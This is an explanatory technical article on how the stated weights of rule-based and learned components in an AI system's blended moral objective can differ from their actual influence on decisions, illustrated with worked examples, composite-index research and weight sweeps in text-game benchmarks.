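# Diagnosing which component of a blended moral objective drives an AI system's decisions

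## What is a blended moral objective, and when does one part of it drive a decision?

A blended moral objective is a weighted sum of two moral scores that an AI system uses to choose its actions, or that its designers use to train it. One score deducts points when an action breaks an explicit rule. The other comes from a model trained on examples of moral or preference judgements, and this model can score any action, including actions that no rule covers. Researchers have built sums of this general kind into game-playing agents, simulated self-driving cars and chatbots.

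How much one part of a blended objective affects decisions depends on its weight, which decisions come up, and how far the options differ on each score. If a designer multiplies the rule score by 0.7 and the learned score by 0.3, the rule score can settle nearly every decision or hardly any, even though its weight is more than twice as large. The number a designer assigns to a part is its nominal weight. Its effective influence is how much it affects what the system does, a term that has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to measure it. Hidden dominance occurs when one part settles most decisions although a reader would expect otherwise from the nominal weights.

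A component's weight alone does not establish its influence on decisions, though the two are easily confused. *The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated driving agent trained for moments when braking can no longer prevent a collision and the car must hold its course or swerve. The training signal gave a weight of 0.3 to hard safety constraints and 0.7 to a model of human preferences trained on the judgements of two college raters. According to the paper, this split makes the learned preferences "the dominant signal". That may well be right, but at that point in the paper the only support for the claim is the two weights.

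### The formula

Designers combine rules with a learned score because each makes up for a weakness in the other. Anyone can inspect a written rule, but it does not cover the cases its author failed to foresee. Mbrice and colleagues argue that an instruction such as "minimise casualties" is simple to write but leaves out the context and implicit duties that people weigh in hard cases. A learned model can learn some of these from examples, but it can also learn the biases of the people who supplied them.

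Let *a* stand for an action. The blended score is

S(a) = wR(a) + (1 − w)L(a)

The rule component, R(a), is 0 when the action breaks no rule, −1 when it breaks one seriously, and in between for minor violations. The learned component, L(a), runs from 0 for the worst actions to 1 for the best. The rules have a nominal weight w, between 0 and 1, and the learned component has a nominal weight of 1 − w. The system computes the score S for every available action and takes the action with the highest score.

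Only differences between options matter to the choice. With two options, A and B, the difference is

S(A) − S(B) = w[R(A) − R(B)] + (1 − w)[L(A) − L(B)]

and A wins if the result is positive. The two terms on the right are the weighted gaps, one for rules and one for the learned score. If both options keep every rule, the rule gap is zero whatever the value of w. A designer could put 0.99 on the rules and the learned component would still make that decision alone.

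A sum also lets a good score on one part offset a bad score on the other. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) advises against treating violations as a penalty on reward because, when reward has no upper limit, some reward may be large enough to make a violation worthwhile. The paper's agent estimates expected violations and expected reward separately. It compares actions by expected violations first and uses expected reward only to break ties.

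The formula above is less exposed to the problem, because L cannot exceed 1. At w = 0.7, a serious violation lowers the total by 0.7 and the best possible learned score adds only 0.3, so a seriously rule-breaking action can never beat a clean one. But a small violation with R = −0.1 lowers the total by only 0.07, which a modest advantage in L can offset. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, test an alternative in which reward counts only while an episode stays within a budget of violations, but they note that most systems with several objectives use a linear combination with hand-chosen weights.

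### Blending when the system acts, and blending when it trains

Many of these systems are trained by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to adjust a system so that it takes actions that earn more reward. Reward is the number the system receives after each step. A policy is the rule the system uses to pick its actions, usually a trained network.

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) gives an example of a moral reward. A robot has to carry a package over a narrow bridge. It earns 1 point for delivering the package, loses 1 for pushing someone into the river, and earns 1 when it has rescued everyone in the water. A designer can add these numbers into a single reward, or keep the task points and the moral points as separate entries in a list and combine them afterwards with a weight for each.

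A designer can apply the blending formula when the system acts or when it is trained. In an action-time blend, the system computes both scores for every decision, so an investigator can read them, change the weight w, and immediately see whether the choice changes. In a training-time blend, the formula only computes the reward during training. The trained policy doesn't contain w, so changing the weight requires retraining.

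The Jiminy Cricket agents are an early example of a blended moral objective, and they act directly on the blended values. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) labelled the morally significant actions a player can take in 25 text adventures by the 1980s games company Infocom, working through more than 400,000 lines of source code. In walkthroughs written by human experts, 17.2 per cent of the actions that the games rewarded were immoral.

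The agent learned a Q-value for each possible action, which is an estimate of how much game reward would follow. A separate language model, trained on short descriptions of everyday right and wrong, scored each action for immorality. Whenever that score passed a threshold, the method subtracted 10 from the action's Q-value, a penalty so large on this scale that it effectively bans the action.

The penalty partly worked. Hendrycks and colleagues measured immorality by adding up severity marks, from 1 to 3, for the harmful actions in each episode. The average fell from 3.13 to 1.90, a drop of 39 per cent (the paper's text gives 64 per cent, which does not match its own averages). Progress through the games hardly changed, at 3.64 per cent completion against 3.68. When they replaced the language model with the games' own moral labels and kept the penalty at 10, immorality dropped to 0.13. Conduct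 differed this much under the same coefficient because the penalty applies only where the component behind it detects harm, and the language model got just 63.4 per cent of the answers right on a hard test of commonsense morality.

These agents blend a moral penalty with progress in a game, whereas the formula above blends rules with a second moral score. In both cases, the system adds the parts and takes the action with the highest total.

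They also involve both acting and training, because the penalty applies while the agent is still learning. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) class the method as training-time for that reason in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*. They contrast it with their own method, which mixes an ethics classifier into the choices of an agent that has already finished training. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried a simpler training-time version, which subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each action that the language model flagged, and immorality was 2.15. That is worse than 1.90, but a 0.5-point reward penalty and a 10-point Q-value penalty are not comparable in size, so the result does not show whether it is better to penalize the reward or the Q-values.

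For chatbots, the blended objective is normally used in training. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a chatbot on the score of a reward model (a network that predicts which answers people will prefer) plus weighted points for features such as a short apology or a judgemental tone.

A more recent example blends clinical scores rather than moral ones. *TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) trained therapy chatbots on a language model's ratings of nine therapeutic skills, each scaled from 0 to 1, and subtracted 0.1 for each of four safety violations, such as recommending medication or failing to respond to a crisis. A perfect session could therefore earn 9 points for skill, while a session with all four violations would lose only 0.4. The violation rate, as judged by human raters, still fell from 0.38 to 0.20 over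 training. The penalty may have caused the fall, or safety may have improved because the therapy did. We can't tell which from the ranges of the two parts or from their coefficients.

### Four decisions at a weight of 0.7

Suppose a company's assistant answers customers using a rule against telling them anything false and a learned component that scores how considerate each reply is. The rule component has a weight of 0.7. In each of four cases, the assistant has two possible replies, A and B.

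| Case | R(A) | R(B) | L(A) | L(B) | S(A) | S(B) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.18 | A |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.43 | 0.15 | B |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.64 | 0.27 | B |
| 4 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.15 | A |

In case 1 both replies are true and A is kinder. The rule scores tie, so the learned component makes the choice.

In case 2, reply A is a comforting lie and reply B is a blunt truth. The learned component favours A by a weighted gap of 0.12 and the rule component favours B by 0.70, so B wins easily. A decision in which the two components favour different options, like this one, is called a conflict case.

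In Case 3, reply A is a cruel lie, reply B is honest and kind, and both components favour B. Either component alone would have produced that choice, so the decision is overdetermined.

Case 4 is another conflict case, but the falsehood in reply A is trivial, a date rounded off to spare the customer some worry. The rule component favours B by only 0.07. The learned component favours A by 0.12, as it did in case 2, and this now decides the choice, even though the learned component has 30 per cent of the weight and the rule component has 70.

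### What it can mean for a part to "drive" a decision

Someone who asks whether the rules drive this assistant could have any of three things in mind, and each calls for its own measurement.

They may be asking about contribution, meaning how much of the difference between the options comes from each component. We can measure this by averaging each component's weighted gap across the cases, ignoring the sign so that pushes in opposite directions do not cancel. The rule gaps are 0, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.07, with a mean of 0.3675. The learned gaps are 0.06, 0.12, 0.21 and 0.12, with a mean of 0.1275. The two means add up to 0.495, of which the rules contribute 74 per cent.

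That is close to the nominal 70 per cent, but only because half the cases in the table contain a serious lie. If the assistant met only decisions like cases 1 and 4, the rule gaps would add up to 0.07 and the learned gaps to 0.18, and the rules' share would fall to 28 per cent at the same weight. A component's measured contribution therefore depends on the set of decisions as well as the formula.

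They may instead be asking whether the component was necessary, meaning that the system would have chosen differently without it. Necessity is all-or-nothing, unlike contribution, and a component can contribute a lot to a decision without being necessary. In case 3, the two replies are 0.91 apart, the widest margin in the table. The rules supply 0.70 of that margin but aren't necessary, because the learned component alone would have picked the same reply.

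The remaining possibility is the exchange rate, which is how much the learned score must rise to make up for each one-unit fall in the rule score. It equals w/(1 − w). Unlike contribution and necessity, it does not depend on which decisions come up, and a designer sets it directly by choosing w.

The confusion between exchange rates and importance is older than moral AI. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, studied it in league tables of countries and universities, which add up weighted indicators such as income, schooling and life expectancy. Compilers sometimes set the weights by asking experts to divide 100 tokens among the indicators, with more tokens for those that matter more. The public also reads the weights as measures of importance. But Paruolo and colleagues point out that the ratio of two weights in a weighted sum determines only how far one indicator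 must rise to offset a fall in the other. Compilers have to measure how much each indicator contributes to the final ranking afterwards, on the data. Paruolo and colleagues did this for six well-known indices and found that the stated weights hardly ever matched the measured importance.

In finance, Beauducel and Kock (2026) observe in *Purely analytic composites* that a fund with 60 per cent of its money in shares and 40 per cent in bonds may get its risk from them in quite different proportions. None of these weighted sums involves moral scores, but the point about weights is algebraic and holds whatever the scores measure.

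Two of the meanings lead to opposite conclusions about the agents that Singh and colleagues trained. The agents play a survival game called Craftax for the game's own reward, and in the basic set-up they lose 10 points for every ethical violation, such as killing a harmless animal. Singh and colleagues describe the game reward as dominant and the ethical part as a margin. That is plausible as a claim about contribution over a whole episode, because the game rewards every kind of progress while the penalty applies only when an agent does something wrong. But they also estimate that one such killing is worth about 2.5 points of game return. When an agent could kill a cow for food, the penalty therefore outweighs the gain four to one and should drive that choice, even though game reward drives most of what the agent does.

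For the assistant with four decisions, rules supply 74 per cent of the weighted gap, but here too measures of necessity or of the exchange rate will give different answers for the same cases at the same weight. So a designer who states that "rules count for 70 per cent" needs to say whether this refers to the exchange rate, contribution or necessity. A claim about the exchange rate describes the formula, and the designer can confirm it before the system makes any choices. If the claim is about contribution or necessity, it is a prediction about behaviour, and the designer needs to specify which decisions it covers and the method of measurement.

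## Why can a part's stated weight differ from its influence?

A weight multiplies a score, so a component's influence depends on both. Its influence can differ from its stated weight depending on how widely each score varies, how closely the two scores move together, how often the rules apply, and whether a score varies among the options in one decision or only from one decision to the next.

### Spread

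If the rule score barely changes from one action to another while the learned score varies widely, the learned score will account for most of the changes in the total, even at a small weight. Statisticians measure this spread by the variance, which is the average squared distance of a score from its mean, or by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance.

Write the total as S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is the rule score and x₂ the learned score. The covariance of two quantities, written Cov, measures how far they rise and fall together. The variance of S is its covariance with itself, and covariance adds up across the terms of a sum, so the variance splits exactly into one piece per component:

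Var(S) = w₁Cov(x₁, S) + w₂Cov(x₂, S)

Dividing a component's piece by the whole gives its variance share:

share of component i = wᵢCov(xᵢ, S) / Var(S)

If the two scores are uncorrelated, each piece reduces to wᵢ²Var(xᵢ). For example, the rules might have a weight of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 1, while the learned component has a weight of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 5. The piece for the rules is then 0.49 × 1 = 0.49, and the piece for the learned component is 0.09 × 25 = 2.25. The rules account for 18 per cent of the variance and the learned component for 82 per cent. To give the rules 70 per cent of the variance, the designer would need weights of about 0.88 for the rules and 0.12 for the learned component.

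The variance share squares the weights, which exaggerates differences between them. Even if both scores had the same standard deviation, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would give variance shares of 84 and 16 per cent. Shares based on the average size of the weighted gaps avoid this squaring. With the same weights, standard deviations of 1 and 5, and distributions of the same shape, the rules' share would be 32 per cent by this measure and 18 per cent by variance.

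If the gaps between pairs of options in this example follow a bell curve, the two components favour different options in half of all decisions, and the learned component determines the choice in 72 per cent of those conflicts with 30 per cent of the weight.

Putting both scores on a scale from 0 to 1 does not solve the problem, because they can still have different variances. For example, a learned model might score nearly every reply between 0.6 and 0.8. Dividing each score by its own standard deviation equalises the spreads, which also affect how strongly each component influences a policy in training, but it leaves the correlation between the scores unchanged.

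### Correlation

Actions that break moral rules often score badly under a learned moral model too, so the two scores are likely to be correlated. Correlation is covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. Squaring a score's correlation with the total gives the proportion of the total's variance that a straight-line prediction from that score alone would capture.

Suppose both scores have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between them is 0.9, and the weights are again 0.7 for the rule score and 0.3 for the learned score. The variance of the total is 0.49 + 0.09 + 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.958. The rule score's covariance with the total is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97, so its squared correlation with the total is 0.97²/0.958, or 0.98. The same calculation for the learned score gives 0.90. The learned score alone therefore predicts the total almost as well as the rule score alone, despite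 the 70/30 weights.

The variance shares in this example are 71 and 29 per cent, which look just like the weights. They disagree with the squared correlations because variance shares divide up the overlap between the scores, while squared correlations count it in full for each component. That is why the squared correlations, 0.98 and 0.90, add up to more than 1. Neither treatment is the right one, because a component's unique contribution to the variance of a total has an unambiguous definition only if the components are uncorrelated, as Carlson (2014) shows in *What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish*.

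If the score gaps between options follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.9 means that the two components favour different options in only about 14 decisions out of 100. The final decision follows the rules in about 10 of those and the learned component in about 4. Swapping the two weights would change only about 6 decisions in 100.

With three or more components, correlations between them can also give equally weighted components unequal influence. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration when scoring staff, and the three scores have equal spread. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 and publications are uncorrelated with either, the squared correlation with the total score is 0.66 for both teaching and administration but only 0.23 for publications. By this measure, teaching has nearly three times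 as much influence as publications.

### Rules that seldom apply

The rule component can't separate two options that both keep every rule. UK government guidance for policy analysts, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), illustrates this with buying a family car. Safety matters a great deal to the buyers, but if all the cars on their list score about the same for safety, it doesn't help them choose, so the guidance recommends giving it a low weight. Under this method, called swing weighting, people set each criterion's weight by how much the gap between the best and worst options on that criterion matters to them.

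Swing weighting suits a single purchase, where the buyers know the options in advance. An AI system uses the same weights for thousands of decisions, and the gaps between the options' scores differ from one decision to the next. A designer could rescale each score within each decision so that the best option gets 1 and the worst gets 0, but then a trivial fib would count as much as a serious lie whenever the fib was the most dishonest option available.

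The variance share can also be misleading when a component rarely separates the options. Suppose an assistant chooses between two replies, presented in random order. In 2 per cent of decisions, one reply contains a serious lie, which lowers its rule score by a full point. In the other 98 per cent, both replies follow the rules. The gap on the learned score has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the weights are 0.7 for the rules and 0.3 for the learned score. The learned component alone settles 98 per cent of the decisions, yet the rules have a variance share of 73 per cent, because squaring the gaps magnifies the few large ones.

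If a serious lie comes up in only 1 decision in 1,000, the rules' variance share falls to 12 per cent. The formula and weights are unchanged, and the rules still determine the choice whenever a serious lie is an option. Explicit moral rules will often carry large penalties that seldom apply, so their variance share is a poor guide to how many decisions they determine.

### Variation between situations

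If a learned model scores every reply to a medical question 0.3 lower than a similar reply to a cooking question, the 0.3 cancels out whenever the system compares two replies to the same question, but it still adds to the variance of the learned score across all replies. An investigator who pools scores from many situations can therefore overstate the learned component's influence.

Reward models show how large this effect can be. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used six reward models, which rate general helpfulness rather than morality, to score chatbot answers that people had also rated. Between 34 and 64 per cent of the variance in the models' scores lay between prompts, compared with about zero for the human ratings. A common way of training reward models helps explain the difference, because it uses only comparisons between answers to the same prompt and so doesn't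 fix the general level of the scores for each prompt.

If a learned score and a rule score are uncorrelated and have equal weights and equal overall variance, each accounts for 50 per cent of the variance pooled across all decisions. But if 64 per cent of the learned score's variance lies between decisions and none of the rule score's does, the learned score accounts for only 26 per cent of the variance within decisions, which is the variance that matters for choices.

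Variation between prompts matters when a designer uses the scores to select from a pool of answers to many prompts, for example to build a training set. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this by keeping the top-scoring 30 per cent of such a pool. They then subtracted from each score the model's average score for other answers to the same prompt, and selected again. The subtraction left every ranking within a prompt unchanged but replaced 23 to 50 per cent of the selected answers. The new selections were worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4. Human ratings in that pool differed between prompts, so the models' average scores for each prompt carried useful information. An investigator should therefore compute a variance share on the comparisons that the system actually makes.

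### Stated and measured importance in six rankings

Paruolo and colleagues offer the fullest evidence on how far weights and influence differ in practice. They studied six indices, none of which measures morality: two university rankings, the 2009 and 2010 versions of the United Nations' Human Development Index, an index of African governance and an index of sustainability.

They measured importance by the correlation ratio, which the statistician Karl Pearson introduced in 1905. It answers a simple question: if we could hold one indicator fixed, by what proportion would the variance of the index fall on average? The formula is

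correlation ratio of xᵢ = Var[E(S | xᵢ)] / Var(S)

where E(S | xᵢ) is the average total among cases that share a given value of xᵢ. To estimate it, Paruolo and colleagues plotted the index against each indicator and fitted a smooth curve. They then divided the variance of the curve's values by the variance of the index. When the curve is a straight line, the correlation ratio equals the squared correlation. Unlike the squared correlation, it also picks up curved relationships.

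They preferred the correlation ratio to the variance share, which psychologists had used since the 1960s under the name "effective weight". A variance share can be negative when components are negatively correlated, and a negative portion of a whole is hard to interpret. Correlation ratios are never negative, but they can add up to more than 1, so the last column of the table rescales them to total 100 per cent.

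| Indicator | Nominal weight | Correlation ratio | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Times Higher Education ranking, 2008** | | | |
| Opinion of academics | 40% | 0.81 | 36% |
| Opinion of employers | 10% | 0.54 | 24% |
| Staff–student ratio | 20% | 0.21 | 9% |
| Citations per staff member | 20% | 0.38 | 17% |
| International staff | 5% | 0.12 | 5% |
| International students | 5% | 0.16 | 7% |
| **Human Development Index, 2009** | | | |
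| Life expectancy | 33% | 0.80 | 25% |
| Adult literacy | 22% | 0.78 | 24% |
| School and university enrolment | 11% | 0.81 | 25% |
| Income per head | 33% | 0.84 | 26% |

In the university ranking, the opinion of employers counts for more than twice its stated weight, and the staff–student ratio, the only direct measure of teaching, counts for less than half of its stated weight. In the Human Development Index, the stated weights range from 11 to 33 per cent, but the four indicators are about equally important because countries that do well on one tend to do well on all, with correlations between 0.70 and 0.81. Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic" when indicators are correlated in this way.

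The largest mismatch was in the sustainability index. Two of its five parts, sustainable use of resources and a "sustainable world", each had a weight of two-sevenths. Their correlation ratios were 0.64 and 0.06, because some parts of the index were negatively correlated and cancelled each other out. The 2010 Human Development Index had the closest match, with equal weights for its three parts and correlation ratios of 0.84, 0.87 and 0.90.

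These estimates depend somewhat on how smooth a curve the analyst fits. The ratio for staff and students, for example, ranges from 0.18 to 0.42 depending on the curve. This makes some finer comparisons doubtful, such as the paper's conclusion that the Shanghai university ranking matches its weights better than the Times Higher Education one. The main result for the 2009 Human Development Index still holds, since enrolment has a third of income's weight but a correlation ratio of at least 0.73 under every curve.

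Paruolo and colleagues asked whether the compilers could have given each part its stated importance by choosing different weights. If the relationships are linear and weights may be negative, exactly one set of weights that adds up to 1 achieves this. It is found by multiplying the inverse of the covariance matrix by a list of the target importances. If that set contains a negative weight, no set of non-negative weights can reach the targets. They ran the calculation for five of the indices, leaving out the well-balanced 2010 one. Four of the five needed a negative weight, which means a country would lose points for improving on one of the indicators. Only the sustainability index had a usable solution, which raised the weight of the "sustainable world" part to 0.41 and cut that of resource use to 0.16.

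The same algebra limits how unequal the influence of two components in a blended moral objective can be. If the components have equal spreads and a positive correlation ρ, then at any non-negative weights the smaller squared correlation with the total is at least ρ² times the larger. A 70/30 split in squared correlation requires the smaller to be 0.43 times the larger, which is impossible once ρ exceeds about 0.65. At a correlation of 0.9, the designer would need weights of 2.48 on the rules and −1.48 on the learned component to get this split, and the negative weight would make the assistant lose points for being considerate.

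A component can have a high correlation ratio without affecting the total, because the ratio measures how well the component's score predicts the total. Suppose the designer gives the learned component a weight of 0. Its score then has no effect on the total, and its variance share is correctly zero. But if its correlation with the rules is 0.9, its squared correlation with the total is still 0.81.

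### Adjusting the weights

In *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017) deal with this problem by splitting each correlation ratio in two. They predict one indicator from all the others and keep the residual, the part that the prediction misses. The share of the index's variance that the residual explains is the indicator's uncorrelated part, and the rest of the correlation ratio comes from its overlap with the other indicators. For the assistant with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and a correlation of 0.9, the uncorrelated parts are only 0.10 for the rules and 0.02 for the learned component, out of totals of 0.98 and 0.90. With a weight of 0, the learned component's uncorrelated part would be zero.

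Becker and colleagues adjust the weights with a numerical search. A program tries a set of weights, calculates the correlation ratios, rescales them to add up to 1 and compares them with the designer's targets. It repeats this with new weights until it has made the sum of squared differences as small as it can. Unlike the earlier formula, the search can handle curved relationships, but it isn't guaranteed to find a solution, and there may be more than one.

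How well the search for weights works depends on how correlated the indicators are. An index of how well European river basins retain water gave its five indicators equal weights, but their rescaled importance ranged from 0.10 to 0.31. The indicators were weakly correlated, and the search found weights between 0.10 and 0.29 that made them equally important. The Resource Governance Index, which rates how openly 58 countries manage their oil, gas and minerals, was much harder. Its compilers gave reporting practices a weight of 0.4 and three other parts 0.2 each. Making reporting practices twice as important as each of the others took weights of 1.30 for reporting and 0.12, −0.46 and 0.05 for the rest. When Becker and colleagues ruled out negative weights, the search put nearly all the weight on reporting practices and still missed the targets.

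Becker and colleagues advise against applying such weights blindly. They use them to find out how far an index is from its stated aims and which indicators it could do without. The same caution applies to Beauducel and Kock's closed-form solution, which calculates weights for standardised indicators from the inverse of their correlation matrix. In their simulations, the contributions matched the designer's targets exactly at every level of correlation they tried. But the formula allows negative weights, so when moral scores are strongly correlated, it could produce a weight that penalises good conduct.

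### Weights as trade-off rates

A designer might object to all these comparisons because weights shouldn't be read as importance. *Weights and importance in linear aggregation* (Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo, 2011) reports that most practitioners take this view and treat weights as trade-off rates, or exchange rates between one score and another.

The objection is correct about the formula. The assistant described earlier meets a serious lie in 1 decision out of 1,000. Its designer may have chosen a weight of 0.7 so that no amount of consideration could make up for a serious lie, and the system behaves that way. The variance share is 12 per cent, well below the 70 per cent weight, because the assistant seldom has a lie to reject. Raising the weight to close that gap would make the assistant stricter about minor falsehoods, which the designer may not want.

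Reading weights as rates can also reveal faults that no measure of variance would. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) applied this reading to nine published reward functions for self-driving cars. Most of them trade progress against collisions, though they are not framed in moral terms. Seven of the nine gave a higher score to a trip that ends in a crash halfway than to a car that never leaves its parking space.

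For a finer test, they calculated the crash rate at which each function is indifferent between driving and staying parked. If a successful trip is worth 10 points, a crash −90 and staying parked 0, the break-even point is one crash for every nine successful trips, and the function would favour driving at any lower crash rate. None of the nine functions demanded safer driving than Knox and colleagues' estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest would have approved a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, which they say nobody should judge by real-world standards.)

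A possible defence of a low crash penalty is that a heavy one would teach a car early in training not to move at all. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. Either way, Knox and colleagues could diagnose the reward functions by examining the terms and imagining a few trips, without observing any behaviour.

Weights that are balanced by the correlation ratio can still fail a test of the trade-offs they imply. The 2010 Human Development Index was the most balanced of the six rankings by that measure. It multiplies its parts instead of adding them, so the amount of income it treats as equal to a year of life differs between countries. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated that an extra year of life expectancy was worth $0.51 of annual income per person in Zimbabwe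 and about $9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's annual income by 52 cents per person and shortened life expectancy by a year would therefore raise its score.

Francisco Rodríguez, who defended the index, argued that such trade-offs were irrelevant to it. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, answered that Rodríguez had also criticised the old index for letting its parts substitute perfectly for one another, which is a complaint about trade-offs. Ravallion proposed a formula with more reasonable trade-off rates. A later article, *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, agrees that the rates improve but finds the resulting country rankings less sensible than the official index's. So checking the rates is not enough to show that the overall results are sound.

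A designer can use the rate to predict what the system will do when it faces gaps of a given size, and compare that with a moral judgement, such as whether a small kindness should excuse a rounded-off date. But the rate does not reflect how often such gaps occur, and it is only as meaningful as its units. Most people can agree on what counts as one serious lie, but it is much less clear what a rise of 0.1 in a learned moral score means. Variance shares and correlation ratios do reflect how often gaps of each size occur in one particular set of decisions, but a designer can't use them to judge whether the system makes the right trade when the components conflict.

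The objection also fails whenever a designer has presented the weights as importance, as many do. *Step 5*, a set of European Commission training slides by Kovacic, lists both relative importance and trade-offs as meanings of a weight, and Mbrice and colleagues took the weight of 0.7 in their driving agent as a sign of dominance. It is fair to test such claims against a measure of influence.

A designer who does want weights to express importance could replace the weighted sum. Saltelli and colleagues describe a method from the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet that compares options in pairs. The option that scores better on an indicator receives that indicator's full weight, however small the margin, so spread no longer matters. With only two components, however, a rule component with any weight above one half would decide every conflict case, and the learned component would only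 break ties. Weights of 0.51 and 0.99 would lead to identical choices, and the assistant could never round off a date to spare a customer some worry.

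## What does changing the weight reveal?

In a weight sweep, an investigator runs a system on the same decisions at a series of weights and records what changes. This takes little compute for an action-time blend, which needs no retraining. The investigator fixes a set of cases, stores both scores for every option, and recomputes the totals at each weight.

### Finding flip points

With two options, the investigator doesn't need to try many weights, because simple algebra gives the weight at which the choice changes. This weight is the decision's flip point. In a conflict case, the totals tie when the weighted gaps are equal, which happens at

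flip point = learned gap / (learned gap + rule gap)

with both gaps taken as positive numbers. Below the flip point the system picks the learned component's favourite, and above it the rules' favourite.

In case 2 of the customer assistant, which sets a comforting lie against the blunt truth, the rule gap is 1 and the learned gap is 0.4, so the flip point is 0.4/1.4, or 0.286. Case 4, the rounded-off date, has the same learned gap but a rule gap of only 0.1, so its flip point is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Cases 1 and 3 do not flip at any weight strictly between 0 and 1, because neither is a conflict case.

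| Case | w = 0.2 | w = 0.3 | w = 0.75 | w = 0.9 | Flip point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A | none |
| 2 | A | B | B | B | 0.286 |
| 3 | B | B | B | B | none |
| 4 | A | A | A | B | 0.8 |

Moving the weight from 0.3 to 0.75 therefore changes none of the assistant's four replies, even though the designer has gone from favouring the learned component by more than two to one to favouring the rules by three to one.

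With more than two options, a decision can flip more than once as w, the weight on the rules, rises. Each flip moves to an option with a better rule score and a worse learned score. So if rule-breaking increases as w rises, either the code has a mistake or the cases have changed too.

In a game or a long conversation, one different choice leads to different situations later. An investigator can replay stored situations to isolate the effect of the weight on each choice. Letting the system continue instead measures the results that people care about, but mixes in the effect of the new situations. Either way, the record should include how serious the outcomes are as well as how many choices changed, because one change from a serious lie to the truth matters more than twenty changes over rounded dates.

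### Plateaus, slopes and jumps

The natural plot for a sweep of two-option decisions shows, at each weight, the share of conflict cases in which the decision follows the rules. That share equals the proportion of flip points below the weight, so the curve rises where the flip points are.

A smooth slope means that the flip points are spread out. In the earlier example, the learned score varies five times as widely as the rule score and the gaps follow a bell curve. The learned component then wins 87 per cent of conflicts when the rules have a weight of 0.5, 72 per cent at 0.7 and 32 per cent at 0.9. The two components win equally often at 0.83, the median flip point, so 0.5 is far from a neutral setting.

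A plateau is a range of weights with no flip points. It can occur because the components rarely disagree, or because one outweighs the other by too much for the change in weight to alter the decision. The second explanation applies to Case 2, where the rules decide the outcome at every weight between 0.3 and 0.75. A flat curve is therefore not evidence that a component is unimportant, and may even mean that it dominates. Counting the conflict cases, or extending the sweep towards 0 and 1, will usually distinguish the two explanations.

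Rules that seldom apply are especially easy to misjudge. The assistant has the option of telling a serious lie in 2 per cent of its decisions, and its learned component rates the lie as more considerate than the truth in about half of those, so changing the weight can flip only about 1 decision in 100. About 95 per cent of those decisions flip at a weight below 0.28. A sweep from 0.3 to 0.9 over a random sample of decisions would therefore look almost flat, even though the rules are blocking nearly every serious lie that the learned component favours. An investigator can avoid this problem by adding extra conflict cases and reporting them separately.

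A jump means many decisions flip at nearly the same weight. They may all be versions of one common decision, or the rule component may penalise every violation equally while the learned gaps are also similar. Near a jump, a small change in the weight can alter much of the system's behaviour, so a designer would want to locate the jumps before choosing a weight.

### A sweep in text games

A sweep by Mujtaba and colleagues shows that real curves can be hard to read. They used MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 choose-your-own-adventure games. *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan, Chan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the set to measure the tension between earning reward and behaving ethically. The games contain over half a million scenarios with labels for harms such as deception and killing. Pan and colleagues also trained agents with an "artificial conscience", a training-time penalty on Q-values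 much like the one in the Jiminy Cricket agents.

Mujtaba and colleagues instead took agents that had already learned to maximise game points and changed how they picked actions:

π(a) = (1 − α)P_game(a) + αP_ethics(a)

Here π(a) is the probability of taking action a, and α is the weight on the classifier. P_game comes from the trained agent, and P_ethics comes from the classifier, which gives an action a higher probability the less likely it is to involve harm such as killing. This blend combines a moral score with game reward, whereas the assistant's combines one with moral rules. It also averages probabilities rather than scores.

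They tested the agents on ten of the benchmark's 30 test games, chosen to cover as many kinds of harm as possible. In the table, an agent that acts at random would score 100 for each harm and about 12 for game points.

| α | Game points | Killing | Physical harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.7 | 162 | 180 |
| 0.2 | 19.2 | 104 | 104 |
| 0.4 | 16.7 | 90 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 15.6 | 101 | 85 |
| 0.6 | 14.9 | 99 | 82 |
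| 0.8 | 13.0 | 74 | 75 |
| 1 | 11.9 | 50 | 62 |

When α is above 0, the killing column describes an agent with a classifier for killing, and the physical harm column describes a different agent with a classifier for physical harm. The points are averaged over agents with all the different classifiers, but their points differ little, so the average is a fair guide to each agent.

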